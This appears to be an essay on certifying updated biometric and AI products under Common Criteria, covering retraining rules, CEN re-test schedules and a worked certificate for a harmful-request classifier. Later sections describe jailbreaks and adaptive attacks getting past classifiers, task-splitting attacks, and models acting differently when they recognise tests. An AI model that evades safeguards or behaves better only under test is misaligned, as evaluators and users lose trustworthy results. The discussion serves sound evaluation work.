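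Certification bodies use the term "assurance continuity" for extending a certificate to an updated version of a product without starting again. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body, describes two ways, maintenance and re-evaluation. According to JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices*, written for European smart-card evaluators, maintenance requires the developer to show that the changes do no harm. The new version is then added to a list attached to the certificate. In a re-evaluation, a laboratory examines the changed product but reuses earlier results where it can.

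*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which covers the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, defines a minor change as one that does not adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and a major change as one that may.

| What changes | Examples | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Something minor | editorial corrections; changes around the product that leave it alone; changes to the product that don't affect the evidence behind the certificate | maintenance |
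| Something major | different assurance requirements; different controls on the development site; a fix for an exploitable vulnerability | re-evaluation |
| Only the threats | new attacks on an unchanged product | re-assessment |

Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The European Commission also warns that a bug fix may be major even if it affects only one part of the product, because its effects are hard to predict.

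### What kind of change retraining is

Neither definition mentions trained models, so the certification body has to decide whether retraining is a minor change. A vendor could reasonably argue that it is, because the code, interfaces, design documents and manual are unchanged, and the vendor's own tests may show the same error rates.

The evidence for a learned component is mostly test results, which the laboratory got with the old weights. A change is also major if it *may* reduce assurance, and nobody can rule that out by reading the new weights. When a developer corrects the date format in an audit log, an evaluator can trace the code and see that the matcher never uses the date format. Comparing two versions of a neural network would show millions of small differences, but not which ones affect how a phone responds to a silicone finger. Different training data can make one detector far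 better than another of the same design, as the nylon-mask tests showed.

Retraining should therefore count as a major change unless the vendor can show otherwise. The laboratory can still keep its findings on template storage, logging and the manual, and repeat only the error-rate measurements and the tests with fakes. TÜV Informationstechnik did roughly this for the LF10 scanner's second certificate.

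The EUCC may offer a faster route. Its annex on assurance continuity, which the legal website Lexaris reproduces, lets a certificate include a patch management process that has passed an assessment, and the vendor can then apply patches under that process. In principle, a vendor could try to have a retraining procedure assessed in the same way, with fixed data sources, fixed tests and a rule for withholding a bad model. The laboratory would then assess the procedure, not each model it produces. This arrangement suits urgent security fixes, since waiting leaves a vulnerability open, but it suits retraining less well because the vendor would be running the tests that the certificate depends on.

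### Three classes of learning product

CEN has written rules specifically for this problem. *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products — Part 3* (working draft, March 2024) has a clause on products that use machine learning. It belongs to the same series as the draft on face recognition. The series builds on Common Criteria, but other certification schemes can use it too. CEN published a final version of Part 3 in May 2026, and some of the draft's figures may have changed.

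| CEN's class | When the model changes | What happens after the first evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Static biometric functionality | never | nothing further |
| Continual improvement | at an update, when the vendor retrains it | a new evaluation after each retraining |
| Continuous learning | during use, possibly after every comparison | remote re-tests on a schedule |

In all three classes, the training data must differ from the data used in the evaluation.

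If a phone's maker sends out a retrained face recogniser in a system update, the phone falls under continual improvement. A phone that only refreshes its owner's stored template after an unlock probably isn't a continuous learner, because CEN bases the classes on changes to the biometric software modules, and a template is user data. But the phone's behaviour still changes over time, so the boundary between the classes is less clear than it appears in the table.

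### Re-evaluation after retraining

CEN requires a laboratory to re-evaluate a retrained product as if it were new. The laboratory backs up the biometric software before testing, then stores the backup with the results and restores it to the product. The restored copy can't have learned anything from the test samples, and an auditor can later identify exactly which weights the laboratory tested. The version numbers in BSI's reports on the LF10 are less precise, because they don't show whether anyone retrained the detector.

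The new error rates must also be better than the old ones or within half an order of magnitude of them. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of √10, or about 3.16. If a product had a false non-match rate of 0.03 before the update, the limit afterwards is

0.03 × √10 ≈ 0.095

CEN's own example contradicts this. A product that fails to recognise its rightful users at a rate of 0.03 may do so at a rate of up to 0.8 after retraining, at the same false match rate of 1 in 100,000. That is almost 27 times the old rate, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The same figure appears in the clause on continuous learning. The most likely explanation is a missing zero, since 0.08 would fit the rule.

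Even the correct limit is generous. A service that makes 10,000 comparisons of honest customers a day could go from 300 false non-matches to about 950, and CEN would count this as no negative impact. Each update is also compared with the last evaluation before it, not the first, so the losses can accumulate. Three retrainings that each used the full allowance would raise the rate from 3% to 9.5%, then 30%, then 95%.

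The product's application profile should prevent this. An application profile is CEN's set of tests and pass marks for a particular use, such as a border gate, and a retrained product has to repeat those tests. If the profile caps false non-matches at 5%, the relative rule hardly matters for a product that started at 3%, but it does matter for one that started at 0.1%, whose rate could triple and still be far below the cap.

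CEN is right to compare the two versions at the same false match rate. Retraining usually shifts the similarity scores, so a threshold of 60 may let in many more strangers than it did with the old model. The vendor then has to ship the product with a new threshold.

Full re-evaluation has the side effect of delaying improvements. A vendor who hears of a new kind of fake might need only days to train the detector to reject it, but the better detector would be uncertified until the laboratory finished evaluating it. A customer who must use certified products would have to keep the worse one until then.

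### The schedule for continuous learning

A product that learns from every use would need a new evaluation after every use. Since this is impossible, CEN schedules periodic re-tests instead. The product first goes through a complete evaluation, and the laboratory then runs a shorter re-test to establish a baseline. The first interval between re-tests is the manufacturer's estimate of how long the product will take to change significantly, or 96 hours if the manufacturer gives no estimate.

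After each re-test, the laboratory compares the false non-match rate (at a false match rate set by the application profile) and the failure-to-acquire rate (the share of attempts that produce no usable sample) with the previous results. It doubles the interval between re-tests if the results are equal or better and halves it if they are worse, with a minimum of 24 hours. It raises an alarm if the results are more than half an order of magnitude worse than the baseline.

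The invented product below starts with the default interval and a false non-match rate of 3%. Its failure-to-acquire rate never changes.

| Day | False non-match rate | Compared with the previous test | Next interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | baseline | 96 hours |
| 4 | 2.8% | better | 192 hours |
| 12 | 2.8% | equal | 384 hours |
| 28 | 3.5% | worse | 192 hours |
| 36 | 4.5% | worse | 96 hours |
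| 40 | 6.0% | worse | 48 hours |
| 42 | 9.0% | worse | 24 hours |
| 43 | 10.0% | worse, and above 9.5% | 24 hours, with an alarm |

The schedule works well here. Tests become more frequent as the product declines, and the alarm compares each result with the baseline, so a slow decline still triggers it even if each result is close to the previous one. If the laboratory followed CEN's example instead of the rule, it would not raise an alarm until the rate passed 80%. CEN leaves it to the certification scheme to decide what happens after an alarm, including whether the certificate lapses.

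The interval between tests has a minimum but no maximum. If every result is equal or better, the laboratory tests on days 4, 12, 28, 60, 124 and 252, and not again until day 508. A product could go wrong the day after a good result and remain in use for more than eight months before the next test. Capping the interval at about a month would add little work, given how short the tests are.

Chance also has a large effect on the results. With 1,000 comparisons, the measured rate is typically about half a percentage point above or below a true rate of 3%. If the laboratory uses fresh samples each time, a product that hasn't changed will look worse about half the time, and the interval will grow or shrink more or less at random.

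Daily tests can't involve volunteers, so the laboratory sends stored samples over a secure connection. It chooses samples that are realistic and representative of the intended users, and few enough to process within an hour. The one-hour limit is tight for strict claims, because supporting a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free comparisons, or more than 80 a second.

The connection also makes the system less secure, because attackers could use it for injection attacks. CEN requires encryption and authentication, but an evaluator would have to attack this interface too.

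The arrangement also seems to assume a single product that the laboratory can access, such as a bank's server. If a million phones each learned from their own user, their models would soon differ, and the laboratory could learn little about the others by re-testing one.

### Test data that wears out

CEN's rule that training and evaluation data must differ is looser than ISO/IEC's because, taken literally, it would allow evaluators to use new photographs of people whose images were in the training data. The rule is also hard to check for a system that keeps learning during use, because its training data includes data from recent users.

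Repeated testing is also a problem because CEN doesn't require new samples for each re-test. The product is not allowed to store the samples it receives, and restoring the backup removes anything it learned from them. But the vendor still finds out how each version did, and can keep retraining until a version does well on the laboratory's samples. A dishonest vendor could also record the samples at its end of the connection.

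Fresh data would solve most of this, but it is slow to collect. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (Schulz, Funk and colleagues, 2025) reports on two and a half years of regular sessions with more than 400 people at a German evaluation centre. Even a collection of that size would not last long if a laboratory needed unseen people every few days. As a compromise, the laboratory could hold back part of the collection and use it only occasionally, to check whether results on the part in regular use had become too good.

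### Attacks are missing from the schedule

The samples for a remote re-test must include some presentation attacks, but the interval and the alarm depend only on false non-matches and failures to acquire. Editor's notes in the draft mention possibly adding a measure for attacks, so CEN had noticed the gap by March 2024.

As it stands, the schedule could lead the laboratory to test a product less often because it has become less secure. If a detector gradually learns to accept almost anything, it will reject fewer real users. If the laboratory counts those rejections in either error rate, the results will improve, and the laboratory will double the interval between tests just as fakes start to get through.

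Continuous learning also allows a new kind of attack. Someone who can present a face many times might change it slightly each time and shift the model towards accepting an impostor. Testing with a fixed set of stored samples is unlikely to reveal this, because the attack would affect one victim and barely change the average results. Stored samples are also a poor test of detectors that use extra sensors.

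Certification works better for products that are retrained periodically. Their re-evaluation follows the whole application profile, including its tests with fakes, so a retrained detector has to pass those tests again.

### The published specification

CEN published *Personal identification* (2026) as CEN/TS 18212-3 in May 2026 and a part on face biometrics in July. The contents list in the German edition, DIN's *Personal identification* (2026), still includes the clause on machine learning, with separate headings for continual improvement and continuous learning. The part on intervals now comes after the part on remote testing.

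The rest of the evaluation has changed more. CEN's *Personal identification* (2025), the final draft from December, reduces the four phases to three by merging the tests under unusual conditions into the main performance tests. Evaluators can use what they learn about a product's limits to plan attacks in the last phase. At the "High" assurance level, a product fails if a single attack within the evaluation's attack potential succeeds. The final draft also makes the clause on machine learning mandatory for any product whose developer used machine learning tools to build the biometric part.

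These changes make re-evaluation stricter for a periodically retrained product that claims the "High" level, because the product now fails if a single fake works. DIN lists a project, begun on 31 August 2026, to turn the specification into a full European standard. That project would be a good opportunity to cap the interval and make attack results count towards the alarm.

### Static models and new attacks

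For a static product, CEN's working draft treats the evaluation results as valid for the product's whole life. If the weights never change, the same image will always produce the same answer, so repeating the same test would waste money.

But the images change as users age and attackers invent new fakes, such as the phone-screen fakes in the 2021 LivDet competition. A static detector's error rate for silicone fingers may well stay the same for ten years while the detector becomes less useful as a defence.

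The companion draft on general requirements, CEN's *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products — Part 1* (2024), is more cautious and limits certification to a fixed period. Each certification scheme chooses the length of that period, after which the product can be recertified. The two drafts are compatible only if recertification involves new attacks. Otherwise, a laboratory could rely on the lifelong validity of the old results and renew the certificate without making any new fakes.

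The European Commission's rules on re-assessment handle this better. When threats change, a certification body may have an unchanged product re-assessed. If the product passes, the body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a narrower scope. For a fingerprint scanner, the new scope might exclude the kinds of fake fingerprint that now fool it. To regain the wider scope, the vendor would probably have to retrain the detector and pay for a re-evaluation.

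## Applying the method to AI models

CEN wrote its retraining rules only for biometric products. Other standards writers, at least one of whom also works on biometrics, are working out how laboratories might evaluate any kind of AI under Common Criteria. Their drafts are early, and some practitioners doubt that Common Criteria suits language models at all.

### Work on the standard itself

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group that maintains Common Criteria, opened a study of AI evaluation in April 2024. Its *Liaison Statement* (2025) describes two resulting proposals, one to extend the standard to AI and one to adapt its scoring table for attacks. Both are now official projects.

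ISO/IEC began work on the extension, numbered 26160, on 3 February 2026. ISO/IEC plans notes on applying the existing assurance components to AI, notes on the evaluator's individual steps, and possibly a new class of security functional requirements. ISO/IEC 19989 took a similar approach to biometrics, adding families of requirements and evaluation activities to the general method. There is a good case for doing the same for AI, because laboratories already know how to check version control, manuals, delivery and access to settings. AI products need all of these checks too, so only the learned component needs new text.

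However, extra text doesn't determine how demanding an evaluation will be. BSI's profile takes its requirement families from ISO/IEC 19989 but omits vulnerability analysis.

The second project, ISO/IEC 25959, starts from the problem that evaluators have to search public sources for attacks on similar products, and for AI no laboratory can read all the research in an evaluation that should take a few months. ISO/IEC counted about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, meaning attacks that alter an input to fool a model. Another 613 had "poisoning attacks", in which someone corrupts the training data. Only 57 had "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw.

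ISO/IEC therefore wants an attack-potential table that uses the same terms as the papers, such as computing time, the number of queries to the model, and whether the attacker can see the weights. Evaluators could then exclude attacks that take more effort than the assurance level covers. The project would also relate Common Criteria's four levels of attack potential to the three assurance levels in EU law.

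The official scope is image recognition, including face recognition, so the table could eventually apply to biometric products. ISO/IEC has reached a second working draft. The project's editors are also looking at threats to language models and to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools), according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the programme entry for a talk by one of the editors. Testing the scores on a sample product is only a possible later project.

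The AI work is connected to biometrics partly through a shared editor. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG 3 Recommendation* (2024) lists Naruki Kai as a co-editor of both ISO/IEC 19989-1 and the new AI study, and he now helps edit ISO/IEC 25959. But a joint group with the biometrics committee has since taken over the revision of ISO/IEC 19989-1, so the same working group no longer handles both subjects.

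CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory, has written a modular protection profile for any machine-learning system. According to *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), evaluators would carry out ordinary penetration tests on AI-specific assets instead of trying to exploit the model itself. These assets are defined in prEN 18282, a draft European cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act. Laboratories could probably run these tests with their existing staff, and the same profile would work for a fingerprint matcher and a chatbot. Stolen weights and corrupted training data are real security problems, but protecting a model's weights does not stop it from answering harmful requests.

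Support among the wider Common Criteria community is tentative. The *Liaison Statement* (2026) of the Common Criteria Users Forum, a group of vendors, laboratories and other users of the standard, lists nine technical communities, one of them for biometrics. There is none for AI, which was only on the agenda of an April workshop as a possible subject for a new community. Members are also busy moving to the 2022 edition of the standard, which comes with 263 pages of corrections and interpretations. ICCC (2026), the agenda of the annual Common Criteria conference, includes a proposal from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the laboratory Serma for products that integrate AI. None of the talks by BSI staff has AI in its title, and ENISA's only listed speaker was on a panel about the EUCC.

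### The objection from determinism

Seth Nielson of the security company Crimson Vista makes the most specific objection. In *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (ICCC, 2026), he and his co-presenters describe Common Criteria as depending on determinism, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an evaluator who repeats a test and gets a different answer can't tell from that alone whether the product has failed.

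Evaluators could partly deal with the randomness in an AI model's output by running each prompt many times and counting errors, much as they count a fingerprint matcher's errors over many trials. A developer can also remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, although small numerical differences between computers may still change the text.

Counting errors requires a rule for what an error is. There may be no such rule for a two-page answer to a legal question, and this is a bigger obstacle than randomness.

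Nielson's short-term solution avoids the problem by leaving the language model outside the certified security functions. Deterministic "mediator" components isolate the model, and the evaluator examines them at EAL 2. For example, a mediator could let a model read customer records but reject any command to delete one, whatever text the model produced. An evaluator can test that rule with ordinary methods. This design is sensible for agents because it limits the damage even if an attacker fully controls the model's output.

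BSI did something similar with the Morpho fingerprint reader when it certified the fake detector and classed the matching software as non-interfering. The buyer of a mediated AI system would likewise get a valid certificate that doesn't cover the model. A mediator also can't judge whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous, because that takes another learned component. Nielson's longer-term proposal, to set limits on probabilistic outputs through packages added to protection profiles, is closer to what BSI and BIO-iTC did for biometrics.

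Other doubts concern certification as a whole. In *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (ICCC, 2026), Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency asks whether the present way of certifying products still makes sense. *SoK* (Patel, 2026) surveys recurring failures in Common Criteria evaluations, including configuration drift, in which a product's settings gradually depart from the certified ones. It lists AI-enabled systems and continuous delivery, the practice of releasing frequent small updates, among the open problems.

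ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) also lists AI among the technologies that may not fit the group's concept of a target of evaluation, which assumes an IT product on the customer's premises. WG 3 has extended its study of the question by another six months and may redefine the term. ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition of the standard's first part in May, so any redefinition will probably have to wait for the next revision.

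### Comparing the elements

How well the biometric method fits an AI system depends on how much of the system the certificate covers. The table compares a biometric product with a narrow AI component (a classifier that blocks harmful requests before they reach a language model) and with a whole general-purpose model.

| Element | Biometric product | Request classifier | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
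| Fixed version | software version and threshold | weights, threshold and text-processing code | also instructions, tools and settings, which change often |
| Correct answer | testers know whose finger it is and whether it is fake | reviewers agree on most requests | often no single correct answer |
| Two opposed error rates | strangers accepted, owners rejected | harmful requests passed, legitimate ones blocked | only for narrow, checkable properties |
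| Unseen test data | people whose data the developer hasn't used | requests the developer hasn't seen | the same, but the model may behave differently in tests |
| Catalogue of attacks | recipes for fakes | disguises that anyone can combine | a different catalogue for every kind of harm |
| Effort score | someone has to make a fake of each victim | anyone can copy a successful prompt | anyone can copy a successful prompt |
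| Assumptions | nobody bypasses the sensor | every request goes through the classifier | they differ with every use |

A developer can identify a classifier precisely, down to a checksum of its weights, but checking which version is in use is harder. A fingerprint scanner is in the customer's building, whereas an AI company usually runs its models on its own servers. The company could lower the classifier's sensitivity to reduce complaints, and customers would have no direct way to notice. A certificate for a hosted classifier would therefore have to require the company to record every change and let an outsider inspect the records.

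It is also difficult to keep test data secret when the company hosts the classifier. Every test request passes through the company's computers, as with the remote re-tests in CEN/TC 224/WG 18's *European requirements for biometric products* (2024), and the laboratory has to trust the company not to keep a copy. The laboratory could avoid this by running the classifier on its own machines. Most developers could probably agree to that for a small classifier, but they would be much more reluctant to hand over the weights of a leading general-purpose model.

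Judging a product by its worst result is easy to apply to AI models. A laboratory can report the miss rate for each disguise separately, as it does for each species of fake in biometric testing.

Writing down the assumptions is just as useful for AI. A classifier protects a language model only if nobody can send requests to the model without going through the classifier. If a company publishes the weights of both, users can run the model alone, which is like bypassing the sensor in a biometric system. The error rates measured on the classifier would then not apply.

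### A certificate for a request classifier

Suppose a company wants to certify a classifier that blocks requests for help making chemical weapons. Its task is close to PAD, since it sorts inputs into hostile and legitimate ones and is part of a larger system that does the useful work. A harmful request in a particular wording corresponds to an attack instrument, and requests with the same kind of disguise form a species. APCER is the share of one species that the classifier lets through, and BPCER is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks.

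The company can fill in the PAD requirement from BSI's 2021 profile almost as it stands:

| Blank | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Attack instrument | single-message requests for help making a chemical weapon, in five forms: plain English, French, role-play, simple code, or hidden in a long document |
| Action when it detects an attack | refuse the request and log it |
| Action when it detects none | pass the request to the language model |
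| Information delivered with the result | time and classifier version, without a score |

BSI's requirement sets no limit on errors, so the company uses the two opposed rates from the verification requirement. It claims an APCER of at most 1% for each form and a BPCER of at most 0.1%, both with 95% confidence.

The first claim takes at least 299 error-free requests of each form (the rule of three gives about 300), or 1,495 for all five forms. A test of the BPCER could use 10,000 legitimate requests and allow up to four wrong refusals.

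A test this small would often fail a good classifier. If the true APCER is 0.1% for every form, a tenth of the claimed rate, the classifier has a 74% chance of blocking all 299 requests of one form (0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74) but only a 22% chance of doing so for all five forms. With 2,000 requests of each form, the laboratory could allow 12 misses per form and still support the claim, and this classifier would almost certainly pass. A computer can easily send 10,000 requests, but making and presenting fake fingers on that scale would take a laboratory months.

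### Where the claim gets weaker

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. It is tempting to write ten basic requests and have software reword each one 30 times, for a total of 300. If the correlation between results for rewordings of the same request is 0.5, these 300 requests are worth only about 19 independent ones:

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

Even if the test produced no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would then be about 14%, far above the claimed 1%. The laboratory needs many different basic requests, just as a fingerprint test needs many different people.

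People may also disagree about which requests are harmful. A toxicology student and a poisoner could ask the same question about how nerve agents affect the body. If two qualified reviewers disagree about 3% of the test requests, the laboratory can't confirm a 1% miss rate on the whole set. It could leave out the disputed requests and report how many there were, but the claim would then cover only the clear cases, and attackers would have reason to use unclear ones.

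Even with a low BPCER, most blocked requests can be legitimate. If the company receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful, a classifier that just meets both limits blocks 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so only about one blocked request in eleven is harmful. Refusing a request on those odds may be acceptable, but banning the user's account would not be. An evaluator should therefore assess the listed actions together with the error rates.

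Passing the classifier doesn't guarantee the attacker a useful answer, because the language model may still refuse or get the chemistry wrong. The equivalent of IAPAR is how often the complete system helps an attacker, and to measure it, someone with the right expertise has to judge the answers. This takes far more work than counting blocked requests, and the result changes whenever the company replaces the language model.

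An attacker could also split the task into twenty innocent questions. The classifier might classify each one correctly, and the attacker could still assemble the whole recipe from the answers. The company's claim excludes this attack because the claim covers only single messages.

### Attackers who can try again

The claimed rate applies to requests written without seeing how this classifier responds. A real attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If the APCER is 1% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A persistent attacker therefore needs roughly as many tries as the number of clean trials that supports the company's claim. Actual attackers should need fewer, since they learn from each refusal.

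Results from real classifiers fit this pattern. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that classifiers added to one of its models stopped more than 95% of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards), with very few extra refusals of ordinary requests. When it invited the public to attack the system, a few participants got through every stage within about a week. In early 2026, Anthropic described a version that needed less computation and wrongly refused fewer requests, so the trade-off between the two error rates can improve considerably.

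In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported that they had tested twelve published defences, including several classifiers, with attacks adapted to each one. They got past most of the defences in the great majority of attempts. Most of the twelve had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. Testing a defence only with existing attacks is similar to testing a fake-finger detector only with a published toolbox.

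Returning only a yes or no also protects an AI classifier less than it protects a fingerprint reader. In early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute described an automated attack on commercial classifiers that relies only on whether the classifier flagged each request. A phone can lock after five failed fingerprint attempts, but an attacker can use software to send a classifier many thousands of requests.

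The company can respond by limiting suspicious use. Suppose an automated attack produces 100,000 flagged requests before it finds one that works. If the company suspends an account after 20 flags, the attacker needs 5,000 accounts. If the company relies on suspensions, the security target should include them, because an evaluation of the classifier alone would not cover them. The laboratory would then have to test how easily an attacker can open accounts and spread requests among them.

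### Scoring an attack that anyone can copy

Disguised text that gets past a classifier once will normally get past the same version again for anyone who copies it, which takes a few seconds. By contrast, an attacker with even a very good recipe for a silicone finger must still obtain a print, make the finger and get close to the victim's phone.

The existing scoring tables work badly for this. Suppose several experts spend two months developing a disguise with specialised computing equipment, unlimited access and only public information. The attack scores 7 points for time, 8 for expertise and 4 for equipment, and repeating it adds no points. The total of 19 is below the lowest passing score in the fingerprint bands, so the classifier would fail at every level. In the general bands of version 3.1, the same 19 points count as Moderate, and the classifier could meet AVA_VAN.3.

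Once someone publishes the disguise, the attack scores zero under either table, whereas the custom face mask in the earlier example still scored about 12. The basis for a classifier's certificate could therefore disappear within a day.

ISO/IEC 25959 could make these scores more consistent, for instance by setting how many points an attacker's rented computing time is worth. Some of the proposed filters need care, though. For low-risk products, ISO/IEC suggests ignoring attacks in which someone trains a model to generate the deceptive input, because the likely attacker knows little about deep learning. Such an attacker probably couldn't devise the attack, but could print and use a finished pattern that an expert had posted online.

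For medium-risk products, ISO/IEC gives the example of an automated cashier that recognises goods by camera. It recommends that laboratories concentrate on attacks with physical objects, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one, and spend little time on changes that exist only in a digital image. This would save a lot of work in evaluating the cashier, but none in evaluating a text classifier, because attacks on it are entirely digital.

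When a new disguise starts circulating, the company should retrain the classifier immediately, but its certificate won't cover the retrained version. This is easier to manage than it is for fingerprint scanners because the tests run in software. The laboratory could repeat its automated tests within a day of each update and have people search for new attacks at set intervals, or whenever someone publishes a serious one. The scheme should also raise an alarm when successful attacks increase, which CEN's re-test schedule does not do.

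### From the classifier to the whole model

The classifier has one task, and reviewers can mark most of its decisions right or wrong. A general-purpose model summarises contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. Evaluators can measure some of its narrow properties, such as how often its code passes a set of tests or how often it reveals a password it was told to protect, but they have no equivalent of the false match rate for everything else it does.

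In its 2025 statement, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 treats functional safety and legal compliance as outside its scope. If the group's projects succeed, a laboratory might certify that a model resists certain attacks, but the certificate wouldn't cover whether the model's medical advice is safe.

A catalogue of attacks also covers much less of what a general-purpose model might face. Even for the classifier, attackers can combine disguises freely, and 50 languages, 20 codes and 100 role-play scenarios give 100,000 combinations. Testing them all at 300 requests each would take 30 million requests. A company with enough computers might manage that, so the number of tests is less of a limit than it is for fake fingers. The main difficulty is that the next successful disguise may not be on any of the three lists. For the whole model, the laboratory would also need separate catalogues for fraud, malicious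 software and every other kind of harm listed in the certificate, and for harmful behaviour that occurs without an attacker.

### Models that behave differently in tests

Biometric testers can usually assume that a product works the same way in the laboratory as elsewhere if the people and conditions are similar. This assumption is doubtful for advanced language models, because their output can depend on whether the input looks like a test.

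Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published the most relevant experiment in September 2025. They measured covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, in more than 180 test environments. After OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid such actions, their rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But remarks that it might be in a test also appeared more often in the model's written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they strengthened them.

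Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model's response to being tested, and that part might not carry over to ordinary use. The experiment doesn't show how large it was. The models are also old, and written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines a model's output. The experiment is still good evidence that a low rate in a test can be a misleading estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

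Larger samples don't solve this problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and in 2% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests, but never in the tests it does recognise. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the laboratory will measure a rate of about 0.2%. With 100,000 tests, the confidence interval will be narrow and far below the true rate of 2%.

A laboratory can make its tests more realistic, for example by replaying real tasks with the users' permission. Another option is an operational test, as in biometrics. For a general-purpose model, this would mean reviewing samples of its actual work, which raises privacy problems, and reviewers would still need a way to recognise errors.

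This problem affects a narrow request classifier less, because it receives one request at a time and usually has little information about its surroundings. It can still do better on requests written in a laboratory's typical style than on those of real attackers, so its evaluator should also test it on real attacks from the company's logs.

### Release dates

Common Criteria certification can take months, even for a fingerprint scanner. The Common Criteria conference's own organisers describe it as "where good products go to slow down", in the agenda's advertisement for a workshop on speeding it up. AI companies often replace a leading model within a few months, and they change its instructions and tools even more often.

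The company in the example could keep using the same request classifier through several generations of language model, because the classifier reads only incoming requests. If the company had the whole model certified instead, it might already have moved its customers to the next model by the time it received the certificate.
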